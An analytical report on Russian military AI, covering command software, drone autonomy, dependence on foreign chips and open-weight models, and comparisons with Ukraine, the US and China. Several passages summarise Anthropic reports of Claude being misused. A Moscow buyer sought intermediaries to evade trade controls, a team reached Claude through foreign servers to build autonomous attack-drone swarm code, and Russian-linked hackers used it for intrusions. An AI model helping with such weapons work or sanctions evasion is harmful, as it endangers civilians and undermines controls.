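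Decision support is further behind. Russian military writers want AI to forecast how far and how fast an attack will advance and what losses the attackers will take, then present the commander with alternative plans. Orders and intelligence reports are largely text, so a program that cannot interpret them reliably will lack much of the information it needs for such a forecast.

Shcherbinin's latest claims go further. The AI he described to Сотак combines information from technical sensors, public sources and satellites, identifies objects and works out how they are connected. It can then recommend what to strike and which weapon to use, taking account of speed, range, accuracy and cost. He compared such systems with those of the American companies Palantir and Anduril.

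This would be the most important use of AI in Russian command if it works as described. Machine learning is well suited to recognising objects and linking reports from several sources, although ordinary software can match a target to a weapon by range and price. The combat trials he reported for some of these tools would normally correspond to about level seven, but they don't show that the recommendations are good or that commanders follow them.

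### Language models and paperwork

Russian commanders have a strong reason to want AI that can handle text. According to an analysis that CSIS cites, they spent more than 55 percent of their time drafting, presenting and approving documents when planning and carrying out operations, so even a modest tool could save their staff hours.

The language-model system at the ministry's headquarters is a tool of this kind. It helps staff find information in regulations, according to *ИИ помогает быстро искать информацию в нормативно-правовых актах для МО РФ* (2026), a report by the military television channel Zvezda. The ministry has also introduced what Shcherbinin called a multi-agent platform, in which several AI programs divide a task. The platform works with documents marked "for official use", a restricted category below state secrets, so it presumably doesn't handle war plans. On 27 November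 2026 Коммерсантъ reported another office use for AI, checking documents and calculating payments for wounded soldiers.

These systems make the low rating for text analysis look partly out of date. CSIS had found no certified language tool in operational use in the Russian military, and expected the military to adapt civilian models, including open-weight ones, on its own servers. The rating may still be fair for working out what a commander intends from a hurried order, which is much harder than finding the right paragraph in a regulation. The ministry has not described any chatbot helping to run a battle.

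### What the 80 percent figure measures

Drones carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions, according to Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of the Unmanned Systems Forces. He also said Russian forces hit roughly 300 targets a day. CSIS uses the 80 percent figure to explain why Russian developers now focus on software for managing drones.

The figure comes from a senior officer in the drone branch, who has an interest in showing how much the branch matters, and "up to" makes it a maximum. It is also a share of missions, and an artillery battery firing twenty shells and a pilot flying one small drone into a truck may each count as one mission. The drones' share of the explosives or the damage could therefore be much lower. Missions also don't always end in a hit. Ishtuganov's 300 targets a day for all Russian forces is well below the 560 attack drones a day that one army alone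 received in 2025, so either many drones miss or he was counting only certain kinds of target.

The claim that drones now do most of the shooting is still plausible, but it is weak evidence of AI use because it covers both drones that pilots steer by hand from launch to impact and drones that find their own targets. CSIS itself describes Russian drone operations as relying on human control with limited autonomy. People also do much of the searching for targets. The Royal United Services Institute's *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* reports that Russia has a substantial number of reconnaissance staff who have learned in combat to locate small, moving targets.

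Drone missions matter to AI mainly as a source of data. In mid-2025 Belousov ordered a database of the losses that drones inflict on Ukraine, and in August staff showed him software that automatically gathers operators' reports. The stored video also goes into datasets for training AI, so even drones without AI can help improve later ones.

### Radio links, secrecy and false reports

Every shared map depends on communications. If jamming cuts a unit off, its symbol stays where it was when the link failed, and a commander may direct fire using an hour-old position. Weak data links were among the main faults of Svod's predecessor, and Svod has to work on a battlefield with far more jamming than there was in a 2016 exercise.

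Secrecy also causes delays. Luzin wrote that the military's dependence on paper limited how quickly it could send and process classified information, and that its automated tools were not very compatible with one another. Looser rules are also risky, as the spyware in AlpineQuest showed. A network that gives a platoon access to satellite images and the positions of neighbouring units would be valuable for Ukraine to capture.

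A faster network may not lead to faster decisions either. United24 Media, summarising an analysis in Forbes, reports that Russia intends Svod to make up for rigid top-down command and slow decision-making. But better information at headquarters makes it easier for generals to interfere. According to Luzin, when Russian peacekeepers left their base for Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, the national command centre in Moscow directed even their journey to the airfield. He expected officers to keep passing information and responsibility upwards until the centre had more than it could handle. He also thought some officers would follow a machine's recommendations to avoid blame, while others would ignore them as out of touch with the battlefield.

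Some of the information is also false. The 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade probably exaggerated how much ground it held in 2026 to offset heavy casualties and lost territory, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*. The institute also found that commanders had punished subordinates for using AI-altered footage to make up for poor results. A program that uses such reports to forecast an attack will start with the front line in the wrong place.

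The drone database links every video to its operator's personal number as a safeguard against falsified results. CSIS says this leaves no opportunity to falsify them, which seems too optimistic. The number identifies the pilot, but if someone alters the video before it reaches the database, the software will still record a hit that never happened.

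## How far does Russian military AI depend on foreign chips and models?

Russian drones with AI run it on foreign chips, and many Russian language-model products are built on foreign models. This dependence most hampers the training of large models, which takes thousands of powerful processors in one data centre. Drones are affected much less because each needs only a small commercial computer.

### The 705 components

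Ukrainian military intelligence publishes War & Sanctions, a database of foreign parts recovered from Russian weapons. In January 2026 it listed more than 5,350 electronic components. CSIS identified 705 of these that came from drones and could support onboard AI.

| Type of part | Number | US share | Other large shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | just under 57% | Switzerland over 20%, Netherlands about 8% |
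| Memory | 122 | about 69% | not given |
| Sensors | 118 | about 38% | China about 16%, Japan just over 15% |

Companies based in the United States made about 56 percent of the parts, and Chinese companies made under 9 percent.

CSIS applies the label "AI-relevant" broadly. It counts every processor that could in theory run AI software, as well as sensors such as accelerometers and gyroscopes, which an ordinary drone needs to fly level. Many of the 705 parts would therefore be in a drone even if it had no AI. The clearest AI hardware in the sample is a few small Nvidia Jetson computers from a Shahed, a V2U and a ZALA reconnaissance drone.

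The sample isn't random either, because it includes only drones that came down where Ukrainians could collect them, in good enough condition to identify the chips. Russia launches thousands of drones a month, so specialists can have taken apart only a small fraction of them. Some parts may have reached Russia before the 2022 sanctions. The percentages are good evidence that American designs are common in Russian drones, but they don't measure what Russia buys today.

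### Why China matters more than 9 percent

CSIS sorted the parts by where the manufacturer has its headquarters. This helps identify which government has the best legal means of controlling a product, but it doesn't show who sold the part to Russia. An American company may design a chip, have it made in Taiwan and sell it to a distributor, who sells it to a trader the company has never heard of. Switzerland's large share of processors shows how little a headquarters can mean, since it presumably reflects STMicroelectronics, a French-Italian chipmaker with its head office in Geneva.

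After the 2022 invasion, direct exports of chips from Western countries to Russia fell sharply, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. CSIS calls China the main conduit for the chips Russia needs. An American memory chip bought through a Hong Kong trader counts as American in the table, although the sale depended on China. Chinese companies also supply parts that the count leaves out, including the V2U's motors and batteries and the board that holds its Nvidia computer.

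China's help to Russia has limits. Two Russian companies designed the Elbrus and Baikal processors but relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, and TSMC stopped deliveries after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, more than 300,000 finished or half-finished Baikal processors were left in Taiwan. The Russian government looked into moving production to the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, but they were unwilling because they feared American secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with sanctioned ones. A small trading company can take that risk more easily because its owners can close it and open another.

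Russia cannot replace these factories soon. Sokolov reports that, under its industrial plan, Russia aims to master 28-nanometre chips by 2030, a technology that dates from 2011. The leading AI chips use 3-nanometre technology. One version of Platform-GNS, the image-recognition toolkit, can run on Elbrus processors, but that gives Russia little independence as long as it has no factory that can make them.

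### How sanctioned parts still arrive

A Russian buyer usually orders through a firm in a country that has not joined the sanctions, and that firm buys from a distributor without naming the real customer. Every intermediary takes a cut. India has also become an important route. In 2024 it was reportedly Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology, after China, and its exports included servers with Nvidia and other advanced chips worth $300 million. Some of this trade went through pharmaceutical companies. It was legal under Indian law, though the United States has sanctioned some of the Indian firms involved.

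*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes such a purchase from the buyer's side. Anthropic found that a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had used Claude to look for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong to obtain European-made goods. The manager's inquiries hid who would use the goods, but in briefings to a superior the manager wrote openly that the purpose was to get around European trade controls.

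The goods included magnetometers, wafers for solar cells and oxygen equipment for aircrew, but no AI chips. Anthropic could not confirm that every customer belonged to the Russian government or defence industry. But a processor could be shipped by the same kind of route, and it is much easier to ship than an oxygen system. Anthropic found this activity hard to detect because each request, such as asking for a price or looking up a supplier, was ordinary on its own.

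Even the most tightly controlled chips appear in Russian catalogues. In December 2025 the Russian company Delta Computers unveiled the Delta Sprut XL, which it called the country's most powerful AI platform. Its data sheet lists Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200 accelerators, all of which are banned from export to Russia. Earlier that year the company's founder conceded that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips", and said the company's contribution was designing the server around them. The data sheet does not show whether any of these machines have been sold, and it is unclear how many the company can build.

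Russian demand for AI chips is growing fast, but companies are meeting much of it with older or less powerful ones. According to *消失的大国* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese column 心智观察所, Yandex and Sberbank built their main AI supercomputers before the sanctions tightened, using Nvidia's V100 and A100 chips. Yandex's best machine has since dropped out of the world's top hundred supercomputers. Use of rented AI processors in Russia rose by 507 percent in a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*, but the most common one among the companies surveyed was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card from 2021.

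### Starting from other people's models

Governments can try to stop chips at the border, but nobody can take back an open-weight model once its developer has published it. Russian developers use Llama from the United States, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. They may train these models further on Russian text, or connect them to a collection of documents so that software finds the relevant passages and the model writes an answer from them. In 2025, more than a third of Russian job advertisements in AI mentioned this second method. The finished system can run on an organisation's own servers without an internet connection, which is useful for an army.

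T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its language models on the Chinese model Qwen and estimated that this cut its costs by up to 90 percent compared with training one from scratch. The Russia Program says that models from Yandex and Sberbank are reportedly built on Chinese models too.

Russian use of Chinese models has grown quickly. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that customers of the Russian cloud company MTS used 400 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. The company's separate figures for Qwen, GLM and Kimi add up to about 434 billion, so at least one figure is wrong, but use has almost certainly grown fast. On Yandex's platform, Qwen accounted for 21.2 percent of use, DeepSeek for 13.5 percent and OpenAI's open-weight models for 7.5 percent.

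There is less evidence that the military uses foreign models than that these businesses do. In the summary of its study of command and control, CSIS says that Russian developers "actively adapt" models such as Mistral, Qwen and Llama for military purposes. In the study itself, CSIS is more cautious. It found no public evidence of formal partnerships between large Russian technology companies and the Defence Ministry, and it mostly predicts what the military "will likely" do, based on what civilian companies already use. The ministry's new reference system for headquarters staff fits that prediction. The evidence is better for image recognition. The V2U reportedly runs a YOLO network that the V2U's developers trained for their own purposes. YOLO is a family of image-recognition models that anyone can download.

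### How far behind are Russia's own models?

Sberbank makes GigaChat, which is one of the two best-known Russian language models, along with YandexGPT. In September 2026 the bank's chief executive, German Gref, said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and feared that the gap would persist, according to Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026). The following month Anton Frolov, who runs the bank's work on generative AI, also estimated that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, and about 12 months behind the best American ones, according to Vesti's *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России* (2026).

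The two gaps are consistent with each other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so being six months behind China would mean being about 13 months behind the United States. This does not confirm the six-month figure, which comes from a company that sells a Russian model.

Sokolov reports that in December 2025 a government AI office at Moscow's Higher School of Economics gave a much worse estimate, putting Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. The office may have been judging the whole field, including chips and research, while Gref and Frolov were comparing finished models. A company can build on a recent Chinese model and release one that is only months out of date, even if it would need years to develop such a model on its own.

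An independent test would help, but the best available comparison only ranks models and doesn't measure the gap between them in months. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) gives results for a version of GigaChat submitted in March 2026 to a Russian-language benchmark. The model came 22nd overall, which is not very impressive for a Russian company's main model in its own language. It came ninth on questions from the Russian school-leaving exam but 70th on a task that requires combining facts from several texts, which an intelligence officer would need a model to do well. Sberbank has since released a newer version, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which may do better.

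Industry leaders had also put Russia's lag at about six months in September 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), so it does not seem to have shrunk in the year since. At a Moscow conference a year later, speakers including Yandex's director of AI development expected the gap to widen because Russia lacks computing power, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026). Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, puts more of the blame on weak property rights and courts, and describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state.

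The government still plans to register at least two "sovereign" models in the spring of 2027, according to Профиль's *Шадаев: весной 2027 года в России зарегистрируют как минимум две суверенные модели ИИ* (2026). The "sovereign" label will need checking, because for about a decade Russia's register of domestic software did not limit foreign open-source code, and a product built on such code could qualify as Russian. Stricter rules for AI software took effect in March 2026.

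### Freelancers, spies and an American model

Some Russian developers have also used closed American models, which are better than anything they can download. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers six cases of work on conventional weapons. Two were in Russia and involved the procurement manager and a small team that used Claude to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones.

The team began this work in mid-May 2026. It reached Claude through rented servers abroad because Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia. The drones were meant to find their own targets, including people, and detonate without anyone's approval. The team trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage, ran its software in simulation, and loaded code onto real circuit boards.

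That is some way short of a working weapon. Anthropic says a group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, but it does not report a similar test by the Russian team. It is unknown whether the drones would have worked as a swarm outside a simulation. It is also unclear how much of the work the team could have done without Claude. The developers already had relevant expertise and hardware, so the model may mostly have saved them time.

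Their connection to the Russian state is uncertain too. Anthropic thinks they were freelancers with ties to a regional university who took both civilian and military jobs. They claimed to have money from the Defence Ministry, the Advanced Research Foundation and another state technology programme, but Anthropic could not verify this. If the claim is true, this would be another case of the state paying outsiders to experiment, but it may have been only a sales pitch.

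The report's cyber operations include a third Russian case. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence, used Claude in attacks on Ukrainian and European targets. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built. Such theft could give Russian engineers a design that no company would sell them, but there is no evidence yet that any Russian drone uses the stolen software.

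Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the two weapons cases. A company can cut off users of a model that runs on its own servers, but Alibaba could not cut off someone who had downloaded Qwen. The freelancers could therefore carry on with an open-weight model, though it would be less capable. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives an idea of the difference. Simulated drones hit a vehicle in 20 percent of launches when guided by software that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had written, and in 1.6 percent when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had written it. The gap was much smaller when models estimated where people lived from their social media posts. Kimi K3 was typically off by 26 kilometres, compared with 20 for the best Claude model.

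Anthropic was comparing its own products with a competitor's, and it used a simulation, which leaves out most of what goes wrong with real hardware. It also tested the models without human help. A skilled engineer could correct Kimi K3's mistakes, so its low score probably understates how much it could help an experienced team.

### Does dependence hold Russia back?

Sokolov writes that Russia is limited by smuggled hardware it cannot scale, and also that it is mastering tactical automation on an industrial scale. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different chips. At the launch rate estimated for June 2025, V2U drones would need about 11,000 to 18,000 small computers a year. That is a minor order in the electronics trade, and each computer runs independently on a little battery power. A company training a large model may need a similar number of processors, but each costs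 far more and they all have to work together in a building with enough electricity. Russian banks reported in 2024 that finding land for one large data centre around Moscow or St Petersburg could take up to three years.

Dependence does the most harm here. Gref argued that the winners in AI are those who can run many experiments at once, which takes computing power Russia doesn't have. Frolov sees an advantage in following, since developers can learn from others and spend much less. Both are probably right, but a follower has to wait for somebody else to publish. KCSI, a centre for intelligence studies at King's College London, also sees a benefit in following, because a model trained elsewhere can run on much simpler hardware than was needed to train it.

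GigaChat's lag matters less to the Russian military than the quality of the best model it can download. Russia will keep improving without inventing much as long as Chinese companies keep publishing good models. If they stop, it will still have the old ones, but it would be more exposed to Beijing's wishes. CSIS points out that China has repeatedly called for international limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russian officials want few restrictions. There is little sign so far that this disagreement has interrupted supplies.

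In December 2025 the Russian technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned Putin that officials who used Western models for daily work would leak state secrets through them. Downloaded models avoid this problem because users' questions stay on local computers.

### Would tighter export controls work?

The component count is the best argument for trying to restrict Russia's supply. If American companies designed more than half of the relevant parts, Washington has more influence over Russian drones than it would if Chinese companies had designed them. The refusal of the Chinese chip manufacturers shows that threats can work too. Nvidia's Jetson is a particularly good target for controls because only Nvidia makes it, and Washington could ask Nvidia to check its distributors more closely. Even partial success would raise Russia's costs and delay its deliveries.

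The Molniya is the best argument against expecting too much from export controls. Its designers deliberately chose parts that are hard to restrict, and its simple homing software needs so little computing power that a control on advanced chips would barely affect it. A control broad enough to affect it would have to cover cameras and processors used in many harmless products. Some Russian drones also still contained Jetsons in 2026, after four years of wartime sanctions.

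Controls therefore seem more promising against data centres, which need expensive equipment that few companies make, than against cheap drones. They may also have some effect on drones that choose their own targets, because the software for this needs a more powerful computer than the Molniya's usual software does. But image-recognition networks can run more slowly on weaker processors, so Russian engineers could settle for worse performance.

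The Russia Program opposes cutting Russia off completely. It supports restrictions on processors with direct military uses, but argues that the United States should offer open-weight models for civilian work, since Russian developers will otherwise build everything on Chinese models and Washington will lose its remaining influence. This proposal depends on distinguishing civilian models from military ones. The same model can help a bank's staff find a rule in a contract or an officer find one in a field manual, and its publisher will not know which of them downloaded it.

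## Is Russia ahead of Ukraine, the United States and China?

Russia probably has a few drones that act more independently than the ones Ukraine normally uses, but this has not put it ahead in the drone war. The advantage shifted between 2025 and 2026, mostly for reasons other than AI, and by December 2026 neither army could use its drones to achieve a breakthrough. The United States and China are ahead of Russia in frontier AI, but Russia has much more experience than either country in fighting with cheap weapons that use simple AI.

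### How the verdicts on the drone war changed

In December 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (Kirichenko, 2025). Kirichenko pointed to Russia's fibre-optic drones, its ambushes of supply vehicles far behind the front, its attacks on Ukrainian drone crews, the training that Rubicon gives other units, and the mass production of a few models. All of this made Russian drones more dangerous, and none of it needs AI. Despite the title, Kirichenko wrote that Russia had made no major technological breakthroughs and that the drone war had not shifted decisively in its favour.

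Russian FPV drones affected Ukrainian supplies. The Institute for the Study of War reported that in July 2025 Ukraine temporarily banned civilians from parts of the highway between Dobropillia and Lyman because of the drones. Ukraine relied on that road to link its logistics hub at Kramatorsk with the front around Pokrovsk.

Kirichenko also interviewed Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Volkov saw "rough parity" in technology between the two sides, and thought that Ukraine improved its drones faster while Russia had more of them. The interview is undated, but Kirichenko wrote that fibre-optic drones had dominated the battlefield since late the previous year. This suggests that the interview is from 2025, so Volkov was probably describing the same period as the Atlantic Council article. The two verdicts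 are compatible, because an army can do much more damage with equally good drones if it has enough of them.

By May 2026 the mood had shifted in Ukraine's favour. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, which covers events up to 17 May, examines Russian casualties, Ukrainian strikes behind the front and inside Russia, and Ukraine's success in shooting down Russian drones. According to Ukraine's defence minister, Ukrainian forces killed or seriously wounded 35,203 Russian soldiers in April. Russia took 141 square kilometres that month, about one for every 250 casualties. President Zelensky said that Ukrainian strikes more than 20 kilometres behind the front had doubled since March and quadrupled since February.

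Most of these numbers come from Ukrainian officials, who had a strong incentive to show progress. Two specialists, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute and Ukrainian drone operator Dmytro Putiata, gave the Kyiv Independent explanations that are easier to assess. Both stressed that Russian forces had lost access to Starlink, a satellite internet service that is very hard to jam. They also cited better Ukrainian tactics and Russian mistakes.

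Putiata said that a Russian campaign to recruit students as drone operators had reached only 16 percent of its target after four months. Putiata also said that Rubicon had grown by lowering its entry standards, and that some front-line brigades had lost their own drone crews to the new drone branch. If so, the branch's rapid growth on paper weakened parts of the army. The price of a 50-kilometre spool of fibre-optic cable also rose from about $300 to $2,500, which hurt Russia more because it uses more cable.

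Lee thought Russia had "closed the gap" in 2025 but had never overtaken Ukraine. If he is right, the Atlantic Council's title was wrong even when it appeared.

Other observers also described a shift in Ukraine's favour. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, from June 2026, reports that Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days in February, largely because it was using more drones. A Financial Times report that month, which the Ukrainian outlet ZN.ua summarised, described Ukraine as seizing the initiative in the drone war while Russia struggled to adapt.

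In *Panic in the rear*, Meduza's military analysts accepted that Ukrainian drones were reaching further than before, but found that neither army had learned to turn a drone advantage into a sustained advance. The advantage also varied along the front. The Ukrainian corps holding the line between Pokrovsk and Dobropillia said that Russia had more infantry and the advantage in drones there.

### How much of Ukraine's advantage came from AI?

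An army can be very good with drones while using hardly any AI. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones instead of infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered all the machines by remote control.

AI contributed more to the strikes behind the front in 2026. The best-known example is the Hornet, an attack drone from Perennial Autonomy, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company. The Kyiv Independent reports that it carries a 5-kilogram warhead up to 200 kilometres and costs about $5,000, compared with about $68,000 for a Lancet of similar range. Meduza reports that a chain of radio relays extends the operator's reach and that terminal guidance steers the drone over the last few hundred metres.

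In May 2026 Ukraine's Azov Corps released footage of Hornet drones attacking supply vehicles on roads around Mariupol, up to 160 kilometres behind the front. The corps chooses which videos to publish, so the footage can't establish how often Hornets miss. Complaints from Russian military bloggers are better evidence that the strikes are hurting Russian forces.

Russia's Rubicon had tried something similar, hitting moving vehicles on the road from Pokrovsk to Dnipro with long-range drones that pilots guided through Starlink, until the company cut off unauthorised terminals. Russian units then switched to radio relays but, according to Meduza, still could not reliably guide these drones at the end of the flight. Meduza also reports that trials of autonomous guidance made Lancets less accurate against moving, camouflaged targets. This conflicts with the Lancet operator's praise for the "Ira"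 software in CSIS's later study. The two accounts may describe different versions, but Meduza's report is a reason to be careful with one operator's praise.

It is hard to tell how many Ukrainian drones use AI. CSIS found that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, told Breaking Defense that the real number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*).

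It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that goal. *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reported in June 2026 that pilots still flew most drones, but these could include drones with terminal guidance, which pilots also fly for most of the flight.

Breaking Defense predicted that a million AI-guided drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would increase killing power twelve-fold, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. If half of 2 million drones became four times as effective and the rest stayed the same, the total effect would be about two and a half times as large. That would still be a big gain for a module costing $100 or less.

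Ukraine's Avengers system, by contrast, searches video from drones and fixed cameras for Russian equipment and passes what it finds to Delta, the military's digital map. Ukraine's Defence Ministry has said it finds up to 12,000 pieces of equipment a week. This figure counts detections, so one tank filmed by several drones over several days may be counted many times. It also doesn't show how many detections were false or how many led to a strike. Avengers can save analysts a great deal of time even if many detections are repeats, but the figure is not comparable with a drone's hit rate.

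This kind of software makes mistakes that a person would not. Volkov told CEPA that trees confuse the algorithms on his unit's drones and that they sometimes mistake a puddle's glint for a vehicle, so operators have to check what the drone has locked on to. There is still foreign interest in the technology, and Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* in May 2026 that Ukraine was offering it to Britain.

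Ukraine's clearest advantage in AI may be how it handles data. According to Breaking Defense, volunteers label much of the combat footage to government standards, and the results go into one military dataset. Companies train their software on government computers and take away only the finished, encrypted program. CSIS says an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, but encryption makes the software much slower to copy.

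Both armies are also using AI to plan. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that Ukraine wants one system to recommend decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander worried that Russia's growing use of AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities could greatly shorten the preparation for each strike. Neither gave evidence showing whose planning software is better.

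### From the summer to December 2026

Warnings about Russia resumed in September 2026, when Schmidt argued in the Washington Post that Ukraine's advantage in adapting faster than Russia was shrinking rapidly, according to the Ukrainian translation by Texty.org.ua. He wrote that Russia had long relied on mass and was now combining it with innovation. His main example was the jet-powered Shahed, which Russia introduced after Ukraine learned to shoot down the slower version with cheap interceptor drones.

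Schmidt went further in an interview with The Economist that the Russian state site InoSMI translated in October. He said that he and others had foreseen the jet engines but had expected Russia to use about 10 percent, and that it had used more than half. The percentages apparently refer to Russia's stock of such drones, but the translation is too unclear to be sure. They give a rough measure of how far Russia exceeded an expectation, though Schmidt only supplied the expected figure afterwards. But a jet engine makes a drone faster without adding any AI.

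Schmidt knows the subject well and also has a stake in it. Radio Svoboda noted that his companies supply drones to Ukraine and that he was calling for the West to produce far more weapons.

Interception figures support part of Schmidt's case. On 13 and 14 May, Russia launched 1,567 attack drones, and the Ukrainian Air Force said it had shot down or suppressed 94 percent of them. The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor that costs about $2,300, shot down many of them, while even a basic Shahed costs at least $35,000. On 6 December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If both figures are right, a jet-powered drone was about three times as likely to get through as an average drone in the May raid. But Ukraine was able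 to stop most jet-powered drones within a few months of Schmidt's warning.

Russia may now be combining jet engines with AI. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December. Some of these systems run on the Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist computer, or on a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. Computers that weak probably only handle navigation, so "autonomous guidance" does not prove that the drones chose their targets.

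Russia also sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours, although such drones do better at night. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia was calibrating AI that steers by camera and using residents' videos to see what the drones had hit. This would explain the choice of daylight, but so would a wish to frighten the city's population, which Luzghin thinks was also a motive.

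Ukraine's advantage from the spring was shrinking in at least one respect. A Ukrainian officer said that light mid-range drones with warheads of up to 5 kilograms could no longer disrupt logistics on either side. The Hornet, which had caused alarm in May, is one of these drones.

Neither side gained much ground from any of this. Texty.org.ua's *Is Russia winning ground, or just paying more for it?* (2026) found that Russia's advance stalled between June and September while its losses kept rising. It used data from Ukraine's General Staff and DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front. Ukraine then carried out a successful offensive north of Sloviansk, Operation Vivaldi. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) put its depth at 10 to 15 kilometres, typical of this stage of the war, and described similar methods in Russian attacks near Dobropillia.

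Ukrainian commanders are now trying to break the deadlock with tanks. *Pribloškė net karo ekspertus*, a Lithuanian republication of a New York Times report by Meheut and Konovalova, describes tanks that kept rolling towards a front-line village as Russian drones hit them. In the tactic, called "Phalanx", troops first cut Russian supply lines and destroy drone crews, then send armour forward under the cover of their own drones. Germany has provided $430 million for the units involved, according to a summary by Vesti. The most promising plan therefore depends on coordinating tanks, infantry and drones rather than on better AI.

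### Four measures side by side

The table compares AI-guided weapons where possible, but the evidence for the last two measures covers the drone war or the fighting as a whole. An empty cell means the report has no comparable figure, not that the country has no such weapons.

| Measure | Russia | Ukraine | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | V2U, which probably selects its own targets (CSIS, April 2026) | Hornet, which homes in on a target its operator chose (Meduza, May 2026) | Makes the Hornet (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026) | |
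| Numbers in use | 30 to 50 V2Us launched a day (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) | 10,000 AI-enhanced drones on order in 2024 (CSIS, March 2025) | | |
| Speed of adaptation | Catching up (Schmidt in Texty.org.ua, September 2026) | Faster, but its lead is shrinking (Schmidt in Texty.org.ua, September 2026) | Brought in Ukrainian anti-drone software (Kyiv Independent, May 2026) | |
| Effect on the fighting | Advance stalled from June to September (Texty.org.ua, November 2026) | Advanced 10 to 15 km in one offensive (Meduza, November 2026) | | |

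Russia leads in the first row only if "best" means "most autonomous". Ukraine's policy is to keep a human in the loop, so a person may still choose the target even where Ukrainian engineers could automate the choice. A Hornet that hits the truck its operator picked is more useful than a V2U that picks the wrong target, but nobody has published hit rates that would allow a fair comparison.

Russia has needed autonomy more since it lost Starlink, so some of its progress there may be a response to its weakness in communications. Russia is preparing its own satellite network, Rassvet, which might let pilots steer more of its drones again. Schmidt thought the network was about a year from being ready.

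The numbers in the second row are not comparable either, because one is a launch rate that may have lasted only briefly and the other is a year's purchases of drones with simpler software.

### The United States and China

Russia is clearly behind the United States and China in frontier AI, even by Sberbank's own estimates, but the order is different for cheap weapons that use AI. Russia has tested and modified drones of this kind during more than four years of full-scale war against Ukraine, which jams them and shoots them down, while China has not fought a major war since 1979.

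The United States is harder to rank because it has recent combat experience, but of a different kind. In *AI & Drones*, an interview with Schmidt, Gardels describes the wars in Ukraine and with Iran as arguably the first AI and robot wars, with AI helping to direct precision strikes on a massive scale. American forces may therefore know more than Russia's about using AI to find and assign targets, but they have had much less practice with small, disposable drones that guide themselves.

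China's main strength in this field is manufacturing. Both Russia and Ukraine import most of their fibre-optic cable from China, often from the same suppliers. Ukraine has tried to end its dependence on Chinese parts, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that the share of its drones relying on them fell from nearly all in the first year of the war to about 38 percent by 2025. China still supplies both armies, so it could presumably equip its own with cheap drones in very large numbers, though it is unclear how well its troops would use them.

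### Is experience worth more than better models?

Combat experience can help a country develop military AI by supplying training data that is scarce elsewhere. The internet data used to train general-purpose models includes few infrared pictures of a howitzer under netting, while a drone developer in a war can collect new ones every day. Tsvok expects the side whose system has more data, and interprets it better, to gain the advantage.

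Soldiers also learn things that are hard to write down, such as how to use a technology in real conditions, get around countermeasures and fit it into existing tactics. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, call this tacit operational knowledge. They argue that people acquire it in war zones and can't get it from open-source AI.

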